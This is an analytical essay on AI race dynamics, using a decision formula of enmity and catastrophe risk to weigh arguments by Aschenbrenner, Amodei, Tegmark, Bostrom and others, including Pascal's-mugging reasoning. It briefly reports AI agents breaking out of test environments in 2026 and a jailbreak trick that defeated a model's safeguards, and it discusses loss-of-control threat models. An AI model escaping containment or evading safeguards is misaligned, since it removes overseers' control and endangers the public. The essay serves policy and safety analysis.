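(1 − p)(1 − e(1 − w)).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The second is the average value of the result if there is no catastrophe. The result is worth 1 if the developer wins and 1 − e if a rival wins, which happens with probability 1 − w.

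Suppose a careful pace gives you an even chance of winning and p is 10 percent. Racing would raise your chance of winning to 80 percent but would also raise p. If e is 0.2, the careful pace is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Racing is worth 0.96(1 − p), which is more than 0.81 if p stays below about 16 percent. If e is 1, the careful pace is worth only 0.45 and racing is worth 0.8(1 − p), so you would race even if that raised p to almost 44 percent.

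The table shows the highest danger that a developer would accept for the same improvement in its chances.

| Enmity | Careful pace carries a 10% risk | Careful pace carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 58% |
| 1 | 44% | 69% |

A developer with an enmity of 1 accepts 34 extra percentage points of danger in the first column but only 19 in the second. The winner's identity matters less as the danger rises, because it matters only if there is no catastrophe. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth (1 − p)e, where p is the probability of catastrophe and e is the developer's enmity. With an enmity of 1, that is 0.9 when p is 10 percent and 0.1 when p is 90 percent. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain therefore have little reason to care who builds the AI.

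When the danger is moderate, even a weak preference for winning can be enough to make a developer race. In a comment on simeon_c's *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a developer who concludes that racing adds 0.03 percentage points of doom (an illustrative figure) for each percentage point it adds to the developer's share of the future. If we treat that share as the chance of winning, with p at 10 percent and an even race, racing is worthwhile for anyone with an enmity above about 0.03. Christiano concluded that it would be hard to persuade companies that racing is against their own interests, and easier to persuade the public that no company should impose a 10 percent risk on everyone else.

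### The argument from China

The best-known argument for high enmity is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even defeat nuclear deterrence by making it possible to find submarines and shoot down missiles.

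A dictatorship with this advantage might also last forever. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them, but a future one could program robots to obey only him. Aschenbrenner adds that he doesn't know what the right values are. He wants democracies to win because they can discover and correct their mistakes.

He also thinks a lead would leave time for safety. A country two years ahead could delay for six months at the most dangerous point, whereas a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons.

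Amodei proposed a similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and achieve "robust military superiority", while sharing the benefits with countries that supported it. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, ranks the actors he most fears might use AI to seize or hold power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and calls stopping it from taking the lead an "existential imperative". A balance of power wouldn't fully reassure him, because each autocracy could still use its own AI to repress its own people. In November Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

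He admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He proposes denying China chips to slow it down, which would give democracies a buffer they could use for safety. In the formula, this raises w without raising p, so it benefits anyone with an enmity above 0. But it also lowers China's chance of winning, which could make China more reckless, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

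Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead. The company expects that a neck-and-neck race would push developers to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects the contest to continue, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If that is right, being ahead in 2028 is worth less than in Aschenbrenner's account, because the leader would have to keep defending its position.

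Some of the people who promote the contest with China also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, as saying that "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI." Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. People who profit from this argument would probably have repeated it often in Washington even if it were weak, though that doesn't make Karp wrong.

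### What the winner would do next

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two. It could hack its rival's AI projects, bomb them, sell the rival a licence, or enjoy rapid economic growth until the rival caught up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options and thinks the others would waste the lead. The precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. It continued after it became clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project, and its success made other countries, above all the Soviet Union, want the bomb.

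Aschenbrenner and Amodei have answers to Gwern's objection. One would offer a deal, and both would use the lead to work on safety. But both want a longer lead than the United States seems to have. Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead is two years, while recent estimates put the actual lead well under a year. Their best reply is that a small lead could grow once AI does most AI research. Gwern's objection is strongest if that doesn't happen.

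Aschenbrenner's deal would also come only once the race was effectively over. Like a windfall clause, it could make a rival more careful only if the rival believed the promise during the race.

Announcing a race may also bring in a rival who wasn't racing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account "performative", meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it describes. If your rival responds to your racing by racing too, your chance of winning goes back to 50 percent while the danger stays higher, so you are worse off than at the careful pace, whether your enmity is 0.2 or 1. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which makes this a serious possibility.

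The result would be different if China were going to race anyway. Suppose holding back would cut your chance of winning to 20 percent, with p still at 10 percent, while racing would keep it at 50 percent. With an enmity of 0.2, you would still accept a danger of at most about 16 percent, but with an enmity of 1 you would accept up to 64 percent.

### An AI that nobody controls

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT whose research group works on AI safety, calls the plan for a coalition of democracies a delusion. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the first country to build AGI would lose control of it, so it would matter little which country that was. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think humans could lose control, but expect to avoid this.

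Tegmark also argues that a company with a real plan for controlling AGI would have no reason to hide it, because if it lost the race it would want its competitor's AI to be under control. The company would have that preference at any enmity below 1, although it might still worry that sharing its methods would help the competitor move faster.

He proposes that countries build only "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals, instead of racing. Companies could build AGI after showing, with numbers, that it was safe. Each government would impose this rule for its own protection, without waiting for a treaty.

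This argument is persuasive if p is close to 1. If p is 20 percent, beating a rival keeps four fifths of its value, so someone who dreads a Chinese victory could accept most of what Tegmark says about the danger and still race. One reader made a similar point by guessing that Amodei puts the chance of doom at 5 to 25 percent, but the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it.

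### How bad a Chinese-led outcome would be

The argument from China depends on e, but its proponents rarely say how large they think it is. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an early concern that anyone might misuse advanced AI became a concern that China would use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages". Even Aschenbrenner allows that a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, though he wouldn't rely on it.

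Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, ranked some possible futures in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He ranked AI with goals of its own as the worst. The second worst was a fierce contest between powers that already have very advanced technology, which could end with one regime in permanent control. This ranking implies that losing to a rival is usually better than a catastrophe, though perhaps not by much.

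Some informal assessments within the AI safety community examine life under the Chinese Communist Party, and their conclusions depend on which effects they count. If the Party no longer feared protest, it might relax some of its everyday repression, although secure dictatorships have rarely done so. Superintelligence might also help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Someone who cares mostly about ordinary welfare could therefore choose an enmity of about 0.3.

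But the best possible future may depend on moral progress that nobody has made yet, and a state that permanently controlled debate could prevent that progress. Someone who considers this very important could choose 0.9 while agreeing about everything else. With the numbers in the first example, the first person would accept a danger of about 19 percent, and the second about 40 percent.

Enmity also depends on how good your own side's victory would be. A critic in Current Affairs calls Amodei's contrast between good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and fears what the American military would do with the technology. Amodei shares some of this worry. He lists democracies second and AI companies fourth among the threats, and he wants to ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

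These doubts reduce enmity only modestly. Suppose a democratic victory is worth 1 and a dictator's is worth 0.2, so e is 0.8. If the democratic winner had an even chance of becoming a dictatorship itself, its victory would be worth 0.6 on average and e would fall to 0.67. The highest acceptable danger in the example would then fall from 36 to 31 percent.

### Labs that expect to be safer than their rivals

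A developer that doesn't care who wins may still race if it thinks its rival's AI would be more dangerous. Suppose you don't care who wins (e = 0), your AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and your rival's has a 30 percent chance. If you are equally likely to win, the probability of a safe outcome is 80 percent. If racing would raise your chance of winning to 80 percent, you would accept a risk of up to 17.5 percent from your own AI, because the probability of a safe outcome would still be at least 80 percent.

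Several of today's companies began with this kind of reasoning. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and the two helped found OpenAI later that year. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei says its founding idea was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, partly by influencing its competitors. Tegmark describes a camp of safety researchers who think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company had better build it.

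At most one company can be the safest, even if several believe they are. In the example, suppose that both developers' AIs carry a 10 percent risk, but each developer believes that the other's carries 30 percent. Both would race, even if neither were selfish or careless. Neither would gain an advantage, and the risk could rise from 10 to 17.5 percent.

Karnofsky expects people to be overconfident about who the "good guys" are, especially since helping one's own side move faster is exciting and well paid. In a later post, he imagines telling a friend that AI could be both powerful and dangerous. The friend grasps the power sooner than the danger and rushes to help build AI before the wrong people do.

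Some evidence supports the claim that American companies are safer than Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government centre found that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These tests measure how easily criminals could misuse a model. They are much weaker evidence about whether it might escape its developers' control. The agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 included some from OpenAI and Anthropic.

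The Party's determination to keep control might also make it quicker to stop an AI that threatened to escape. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl.

### Fear of misuse and fear of accident

AI could cause great harm through misuse, if people use an obedient AI to seize power or kill, or through accident, if the AI does something nobody intended. In the formula, fear of what a rival would do with AI raises e, and fear of accident raises p. simeon_c argues that a developer that mostly fears misuse and thinks it is the most ethical competitor should race.

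Developers care who wins partly because they want to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. Another reason is that weaker AI might let many people make biological weapons before anyone has an AI strong enough to stop them. A developer worried about this would want to move fast internally, and to release as little as possible because it is hard to keep the public from getting around a model's safeguards.

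For someone who fears accidents, this is close to the worst plan. A company in a hurry will patch problems with the easiest fix that works, without understanding what caused them. It can limit misuse by restricting access to the model, but that doesn't help with an AI that its own developers can't control.

Karnofsky similarly distinguishes a "caution" frame from a "competition" frame, and thinks people's views on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, often predict which they prefer. Those who think alignment is easy tend to care more about who builds advanced AI first. He cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 to above 95 percent. Specialists who disagree this much about p can disagree about racing even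 when they feel the same about China.

Progress on alignment may increase competition over who controls AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *The AGI alignment tradeoff* that an AI which reliably obeys people is also more useful to people who want to do harm, though they think some alignment methods could in principle avoid this. In the formula, with an enmity of 0.5, cutting p from 50 to 10 percent raises the value of winning, compared with a rival's winning, from 0.25 to 0.45.

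The two fears can lead to similar policies. simeon_c notes that, apart from speed, most of the precautions are the same, including audits, licences and limits on computing power. A cautious person might also want one country to hurry now, so that it has a long enough lead to slow down later. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both make this argument, but the plan works only if the leader does slow down.

### Preferring catastrophe to a rival's victory

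The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed an enmity above 1 towards communism. Armstrong and colleagues left enmities that high out of their model. In the first example, a developer with an enmity of 1.5 would race up to a danger of 68 percent. With an enmity of 2, it would race at any level of danger, because the careful pace would be worth no more to it than a catastrophe.

It's hard to find anyone prominent who defends this view about AI. Karnofsky comes closest, in a footnote saying that a future ruled by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than one ruled by misaligned AI. He is describing an extreme case, not China. Aschenbrenner and Amodei use language that could fit an enmity above 1, but they also warn against self-destruction. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That is weak evidence of a lower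 enmity, since a rival's AI would presumably be unsafe too.

Enmity can also exceed 1 because someone doesn't mind the catastrophe. Tegmark describes a small school of thought whose supporters, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, would accept more intelligent machines replacing humanity as the next stage of evolution. People who hold this view might prefer an AI takeover to a dictatorship without hating any rival. If they also preferred a takeover to their own side winning, the enmity scale would no longer apply to them, because it assumes that catastrophe is worse than winning.

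A developer that fears losing more than catastrophe might still keep to a pause if it trusted its rival. In the earlier game with p at 20 percent, making defeat twice as bad as a catastrophe would raise how confident it must be that its rival will pause too from 40 to about 88 percent. Governments that dread a rival's victory therefore have the most to gain from reliable inspections.

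## Pascal's mugging and the argument from enormous stakes

Some people who argue for racing say that their side loses everything if the rival wins, so any chance of stopping the rival justifies any sacrifice. They don't estimate how much racing would improve their side's chances or how much danger it would add. Their argument resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary reason.

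### The wager and the mugging

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician who argued that it is wise to live as a believer. If God exists, a believer gains eternal happiness, and if not, a believer loses only some worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so Pascal's wager seems worth any finite sacrifice. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven. Opposite ways of living then all have a chance of an infinite reward, so the wager no longer favours any of them.

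Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, showed that the problem arises even when the stakes are finite. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

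The stranger is almost certainly lying, but it is hard to justify a probability small enough to let you ignore the threat. A standard way of assigning probabilities halves a claim's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. It takes very few digits to describe 3^^^^3, so the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks. If you multiply the two, the threat outweighs everything else you care about. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, and suspected that he had an instinct against arguments that "anyone could make". He worried that an AI programmed to calculate this way would have no such instinct.

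In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him more the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise of 100 livres. When the mugger offers 20,000, Pascal sensibly replies that this is much harder to believe.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average Pascal would gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet. His mistake may have been giving the same probability to promises of every size, though he had just said that larger promises deserve less belief.

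### What makes a case Pascalian

Suppose that someone offers you a chance to save 10²⁰ lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive, and you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the offer is real. The average number of lives saved is

10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁸,

or 100 million. By this reasoning you should let 50 million people die in exchange for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing. If you decide that the offer is a million times less likely than you thought, it is still worth 100 lives, and the person making it can restore the original value by adding six zeros to the number of lives.

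A small probability doesn't make a case Pascalian on its own. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, but it is still sensible to wear a seatbelt. Accident statistics support that estimate, the belt costs almost nothing, and nobody can make the danger larger by talking about it. A case like the mugger's has three features:

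- The probability is tiny.
- The stake has no limit, so whoever makes the claim can raise it until it outweighs any cost.
- Nobody can check the claim, and the person making it gains if you believe it.

### How the argument for racing compares

Racing could plausibly raise a leading developer's chance of winning by many percentage points, as in the earlier example where it went from 50 to 80 percent, so the probability isn't tiny as it is in Pascal's mugging. But people who say that *any* chance justifies any cost would have to say the same if racing improved the odds by one in a trillion. They ignore how much racing helps, just as the mugger wants Pascal to ignore how unlikely the payoff is.

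The stakes seem to have no limit. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that might last forever, and you can make that loss as large as you like by imagining a longer future or a larger population.

People can check some of the claims by comparing models, estimating how many chips each country has and reading the safety tests that companies publish. They can't find out what the Chinese government would do with superintelligence until the government has it. Some of those who describe the threat, such as Palantir, also gain from it. However, they can point to the Chinese Communist Party's long record of how it treats opponents, which is much better evidence than the mugger has, since he can point only to his pale face and black clothes.

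Someone who argues for racing with estimates of the danger and the benefit is therefore making an ordinary argument, which may be right or wrong. But the principle that any chance of success justifies any sacrifice when the stakes are enormous supports the opposite policy equally well. A catastrophe would also lose everything, so any chance of preventing one would justify any sacrifice, including letting the rival win. Pascal's wager faces the same objection, because there might be a god who rewards atheists.

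### Whether fear of AI catastrophe is a mugging

Critics more often accuse people who predict AI doom of Pascal's mugging. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, imagines a stranded alien who asks for 20 dollars to repair a spaceship and promises unimaginable riches in return. He argues that if everyone on a planet fell for this, all its resources would go to con artists, so the right response is to ask for evidence. Cohen thinks predictions of AI doom are similar because they are speculative and the people who make them ask for resources. He also thinks opposite claims are as plausible, such as that AI might bring about utopia and we should therefore build it quickly.

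The main reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky regretted having invented the term, because people had begun to apply it to any appeal to high stakes, even when the probability wasn't low. He wrote that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes don't imply low probabilities. The estimates cited earlier, from heads of AI companies and surveys of AI researchers, are mostly 5 percent or more. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction would mean about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, not counting future generations.

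These estimates are judgements, and Cohen is right that nobody can check them against past cases. But they would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude to make the case Pascalian. If the true probability were one in a trillion, an estimate of 5 percent would be 50 billion times too high. To show that the danger is negligible, a critic needs an argument about AI, not about decision theory.

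The charge of Pascal's mugging is stronger against the claim that the future is so large that even a minute reduction in risk matters more than anything else. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" at 100 million lives or more. That reduction is one in 100 million, so his valuation requires at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Someone can take a 5 percent danger seriously without accepting the claim about minute reductions.

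*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, presents this kind of claim as a mugging. A stranger in a pub tries to get a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's future and realistic, though tiny, chances that everyday actions will affect it, so the descendant can't reject it by refusing to believe in magic.

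### How much one lab can change

A danger can be large even if each person's influence over it is tiny. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers whether people who ignore very small probabilities should therefore ignore the far future. According to a forum summary of the paper, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each with a very low chance of working. Suppose each has a one-in-20,000 chance. Someone who ignores chances below one in 10,000 would launch none of them, yet launching 100,000 would stop the asteroid more than 99 percent of the time. Kosonen concludes it is plausible that we should consider what everyone's efforts can achieve together.

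One reader objected that people choose only their own actions, so they have no reason to care about a probability that depends on what others do. The objection is reasonable when the others are strangers, but AI companies are few enough to negotiate, and an agreement would let them choose together.

A lab that says it must race to stop China from winning faces the same question. If other American companies would carry on and hire its staff, its withdrawal might raise China's chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points. The claim that everything is lost if China wins would then justify only a thousandth of the sacrifice it seems to. A leading lab has more influence. If three American companies and one Chinese developer were equally likely to win, one American company's departure would raise the Chinese developer's chance from 25 to 33 percent.

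Labs sometimes excuse the danger they create by saying that others would build the technology anyway. If that is true, others would probably also beat the rival anyway. A lab that claims to decide who wins while barely adding to the danger needs to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as being far ahead of the other American companies or much more careful than they are, but the size of the stakes doesn't explain the difference.

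### Why the size of the stake cancels

Let S be how much better your own safe victory would be than a catastrophe. With enmity e, a rival's safe victory loses you eS. Suppose that racing lowers the probability of that victory by x and raises the probability of catastrophe by y. On average, racing gains exS and loses yS, so the difference is

S(ex − y).

Racing lowers the rival's chance of winning by x and raises the chance of catastrophe by y. In the table, x is 20 percentage points and y is 5. If a catastrophe means the loss of S lives and a rival's victory counts as the loss of a fraction e of them, the expected gain from racing is exS lives and the expected loss is yS. Racing is therefore better if ex is greater than y. A larger S widens the gap between the two options but can't change which is better.

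| Lives at stake | Enmity | Average gain from racing | Average loss from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.2 | 320 million | 400 million |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 800 million | 400 million |
| 10²⁰ | 0.5 | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

Whether 8 billion or 10²⁰ lives are at stake, pausing is better at an enmity of 0.2 and racing is better at 0.5. For the same reason, the levels of danger accepted in the previous section didn't depend on how much the future is worth.

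Larger stakes make ordinary harms matter less. Racing might cause deaths through rushed products, and pausing might cause deaths by delaying new medicines. Suppose one option causes a million more of these deaths than the other. With 8 billion lives at stake, that difference could reverse the decision only if the two options' probabilities of catastrophe were within 0.0125 percentage points of each other. With 10²⁰ lives at stake, the probabilities would have to be within 1 in 100 trillion of each other.

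Nobody can estimate how racing affects the chance of catastrophe to within even one percentage point. If the stakes are large enough, the decision therefore depends on guessed probabilities rather than on the drawbacks people can measure. Nor can we assume that such uncertain quantities balance out. Yudkowsky made this point about a mugger who might just as well kill people as save them. Without a reason for the two probabilities to be exactly equal, even a tiny difference between them would decide what you should do.

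The size of the stake cancels only if the losses from extinction and from a rival's victory both grow in proportion to it. Suppose that a rival's regime would halve the value of life for 200 years and then collapse. If humanity's future lasts 400 years, the regime destroys a quarter of its value, so enmity is 0.25. If the future lasts 10,000 years, enmity is only 0.01, while extinction still destroys everything. In that case, a long future is a reason for more caution. People who use it to argue for racing have to show that the rival's rule would be permanent as well as terrible.

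### A benefit large enough to justify hurrying

Some people want to hurry because AI could benefit people alive now, no matter who builds it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people alive today should want superintelligence if they consider only their own lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence under control might cure ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

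His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now is better than never launching it if the probability of universal death, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

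This argument isn't Pascalian, because the benefit is finite and the chance of getting it is at least 3 percent. It still seems to imply that a big enough benefit would justify almost any haste, which isn't true when people can wait for AI to become safer.

In Bostrom's next model, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year before launch. If safety research cuts the danger by a tenth every year, his formulas imply that it is best to launch as soon as the danger is about 19 percent or lower. At that level, waiting another year would remove about 2 percentage points of danger, but about 2 percent of people would die waiting for a launch that would have saved them. If the danger started at 50 percent, the wait would be 9.4 years.

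If a successful launch would let people live forever, the limit rises only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, and the wait shortens from 9.4 years to 9.1. The benefit cancels here too, because people lose it whether they die before the launch or in a failed one. Bostrom likewise finds that it makes little difference whether life after superintelligence would be somewhat better or 10,000 times better.

Bostrom then allows safety research in his models to go faster once developers have the finished system to study. In many cases, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Competition makes the pause difficult. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leader uses up its own lead, but he notes that current leads are only a few months long. A developer that cited his paper as a reason to race and then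 had no time to pause would be following only half of the plan. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or to less careful countries, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Counting future generations can turn an enormous benefit from a reason for speed into a reason for patience. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. For example, if humanity's future would last a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years gives up a millionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in a million.

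Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future people and for not addressing whether the public would consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom tests a moderate aversion to risk, which lengthens the waits somewhat, but Haggstrom's guess implies a much stronger aversion. The reply to a similar complaint under the LessWrong version of the paper was that considering only existing people may be one part of a sensible moral view, and that the paper doesn't present it as the correct view.

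### Ways to refuse the mugger

Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to avoid paying the mugger. Each has consequences for a developer in a race.

Some economists, including Kenneth Arrow, put a ceiling on how valuable any outcome can be. Suppose N future lives are worth N/(N + 10¹²), which never exceeds 1. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives is then worth about as much as saving one life for certain. The ceiling also makes a developer more cautious. If a rival's safe victory would lead to half as many future lives as the developer's own, enmity without a ceiling is 0.5. With the ceiling, both futures are worth almost 1, so enmity is nearly zero and avoiding catastrophe matters far more than winning. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who expects the rival's rule to be worse than extinction.

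Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) objects that theories like this make our choices depend on events we can't affect. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, the value of saving more lives depends on how many good lives there have already been. A developer might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to race.

Others would ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet set it at one in 144,768. A developer would still have to take a 5 percent chance of catastrophe seriously under either threshold. But Kosonen points out that whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how you describe it, since extinction by an asteroid on one particular day is much less likely than extinction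 by a pandemic this century. A lab that ignored every experiment with a danger just under one in 10,000 could run 1,000 of them and accept about a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The rule is safe only if the lab applies it to the combined risk of everything it plans to do.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising claims of unique influence. Only a few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 10²⁰ others, so the probability that you are one of them should start at roughly one in 10²⁰. Promising more lives doesn't help the mugger, because the probability falls as fast as the number rises. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky worries that this penalty could make people impossible to persuade, because if the mugger promised to save enough lives, they would have to keep disbelieving him even after he tore open the sky.

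The penalty is easier to overcome for claims about our own universe. Yudkowsky calculates that about 226 bits of evidence could overcome a starting probability of 10⁻⁶⁸, and human eyes take in far more than that every second. He also doubts that people should apply the penalty to real efforts to prevent extinction. A developer that did apply it could still believe it is one of the few companies that matter, because rankings and chip counts are good evidence for that. It would need much stronger evidence to believe that it alone can save the future, especially if several rivals claim the same.

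Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses a weaker rule than comparing average values. Under this rule, one option is clearly better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Nobody knows how much value the rest of the world contains, and Tarsney shows that enough uncertainty about this makes many gambles with a higher average value clearly better. This result doesn't extend to gambles that rely on sufficiently tiny chances of extreme payoffs. A developer following the rule would still have reason to avoid a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in most cases, but it wouldn't have to make sacrifices for a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping its rival.

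Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that the others are trying to avoid, fanaticism, which is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than a modest benefit for certain. One argument for it starts with saving a single life for certain. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. If you always give up another millionth of your chance in return for a vastly larger payoff, about 28 million such trades will take you to a one-in-a-trillion chance. To stop earlier, you have to say that at some point no payoff could make up for such a small loss of probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism, and thinks the objection about ancient Egypt is a stronger argument for fanaticism.

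The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that choosing the option with the best average outcome makes sense only if you can repeat the gamble often enough for luck to even out, and a human life is too short for that. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed if enough people take them. This reply works less well for AI, because a catastrophe would end everyone's chances at once.

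Even a fanatical developer would have no special reason to race. It couldn't ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping its rival or of causing a catastrophe, and it would still have to estimate which of these chances racing would change more.

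## How enormous stakes can crowd out ordinary judgement

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins in AI, and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be answering Americans who don't want large data centres near their homes.

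Noise and higher electricity bills are ordinary reasons to object to a data centre, but they count for almost nothing against the loss of everything. Bessent didn't apply this reasoning to safety, and Washington was preparing to discuss AI risks with Beijing that month. But someone who took the remark literally could dismiss a promise, a law or a failed safety test in the same way. This can happen even without the tiny probabilities that Pascal's mugger relies on.

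### How ordinary reasons drop out

The head of an AI company might promise to test a new model for a month before using it to build the next one, while a rival is close behind. Suppose this person thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as the death of all 8 billion people, and guesses that a month's delay would lower the company's chance of winning by one percentage point. By these estimates, the expected harm from the delay is equivalent to 40 million deaths.

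Next to stakes this large, a broken promise or a fine for breaking the law looks trivial. Colleagues who advise waiting seem not to understand what is at stake. If an early test goes badly, the leader may reason that the rival's model is probably worse and treat the bad result as another reason to hurry.

The leader's calculation ignores the chance that the test will find a dangerous flaw. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would raise the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that the test would find it in time to fix it. Skipping the test then adds two percentage points of risk, or an average of 160 million deaths, so the company should wait.

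The people who run the tests could have pointed this out. But if a month's delay would lose 40 million lives, a day's delay would lose more than a million, so spending even a day checking the sum looks reckless. The leader also sees no need to check the guess about how much a month's delay lowers the company's chances. If the true effect were a tenth of a point, the delay would still seem to lose 4 million lives, which is enough to outweigh any ordinary objection.

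### Judging your own trustworthiness

Better estimates may not be enough to keep a leader who counts only consequences from making this mistake. Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) argues that people evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. The feeling that you are the right person to break a rule is therefore poor evidence that you are. Yudkowsky compares this to running on "corrupted hardware" and proposes the paradoxical-sounding rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would benefit the tribe.

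Such a rule can do better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a safety rule would do good on 5 occasions out of 100. A company's leader recognises all 5, but ambition makes 19 of the other 95 look just as good. The leader therefore feels sure 24 times and is right 5 times. If each good case helps as much as each bad one hurts, the company does better by never breaking the rule.

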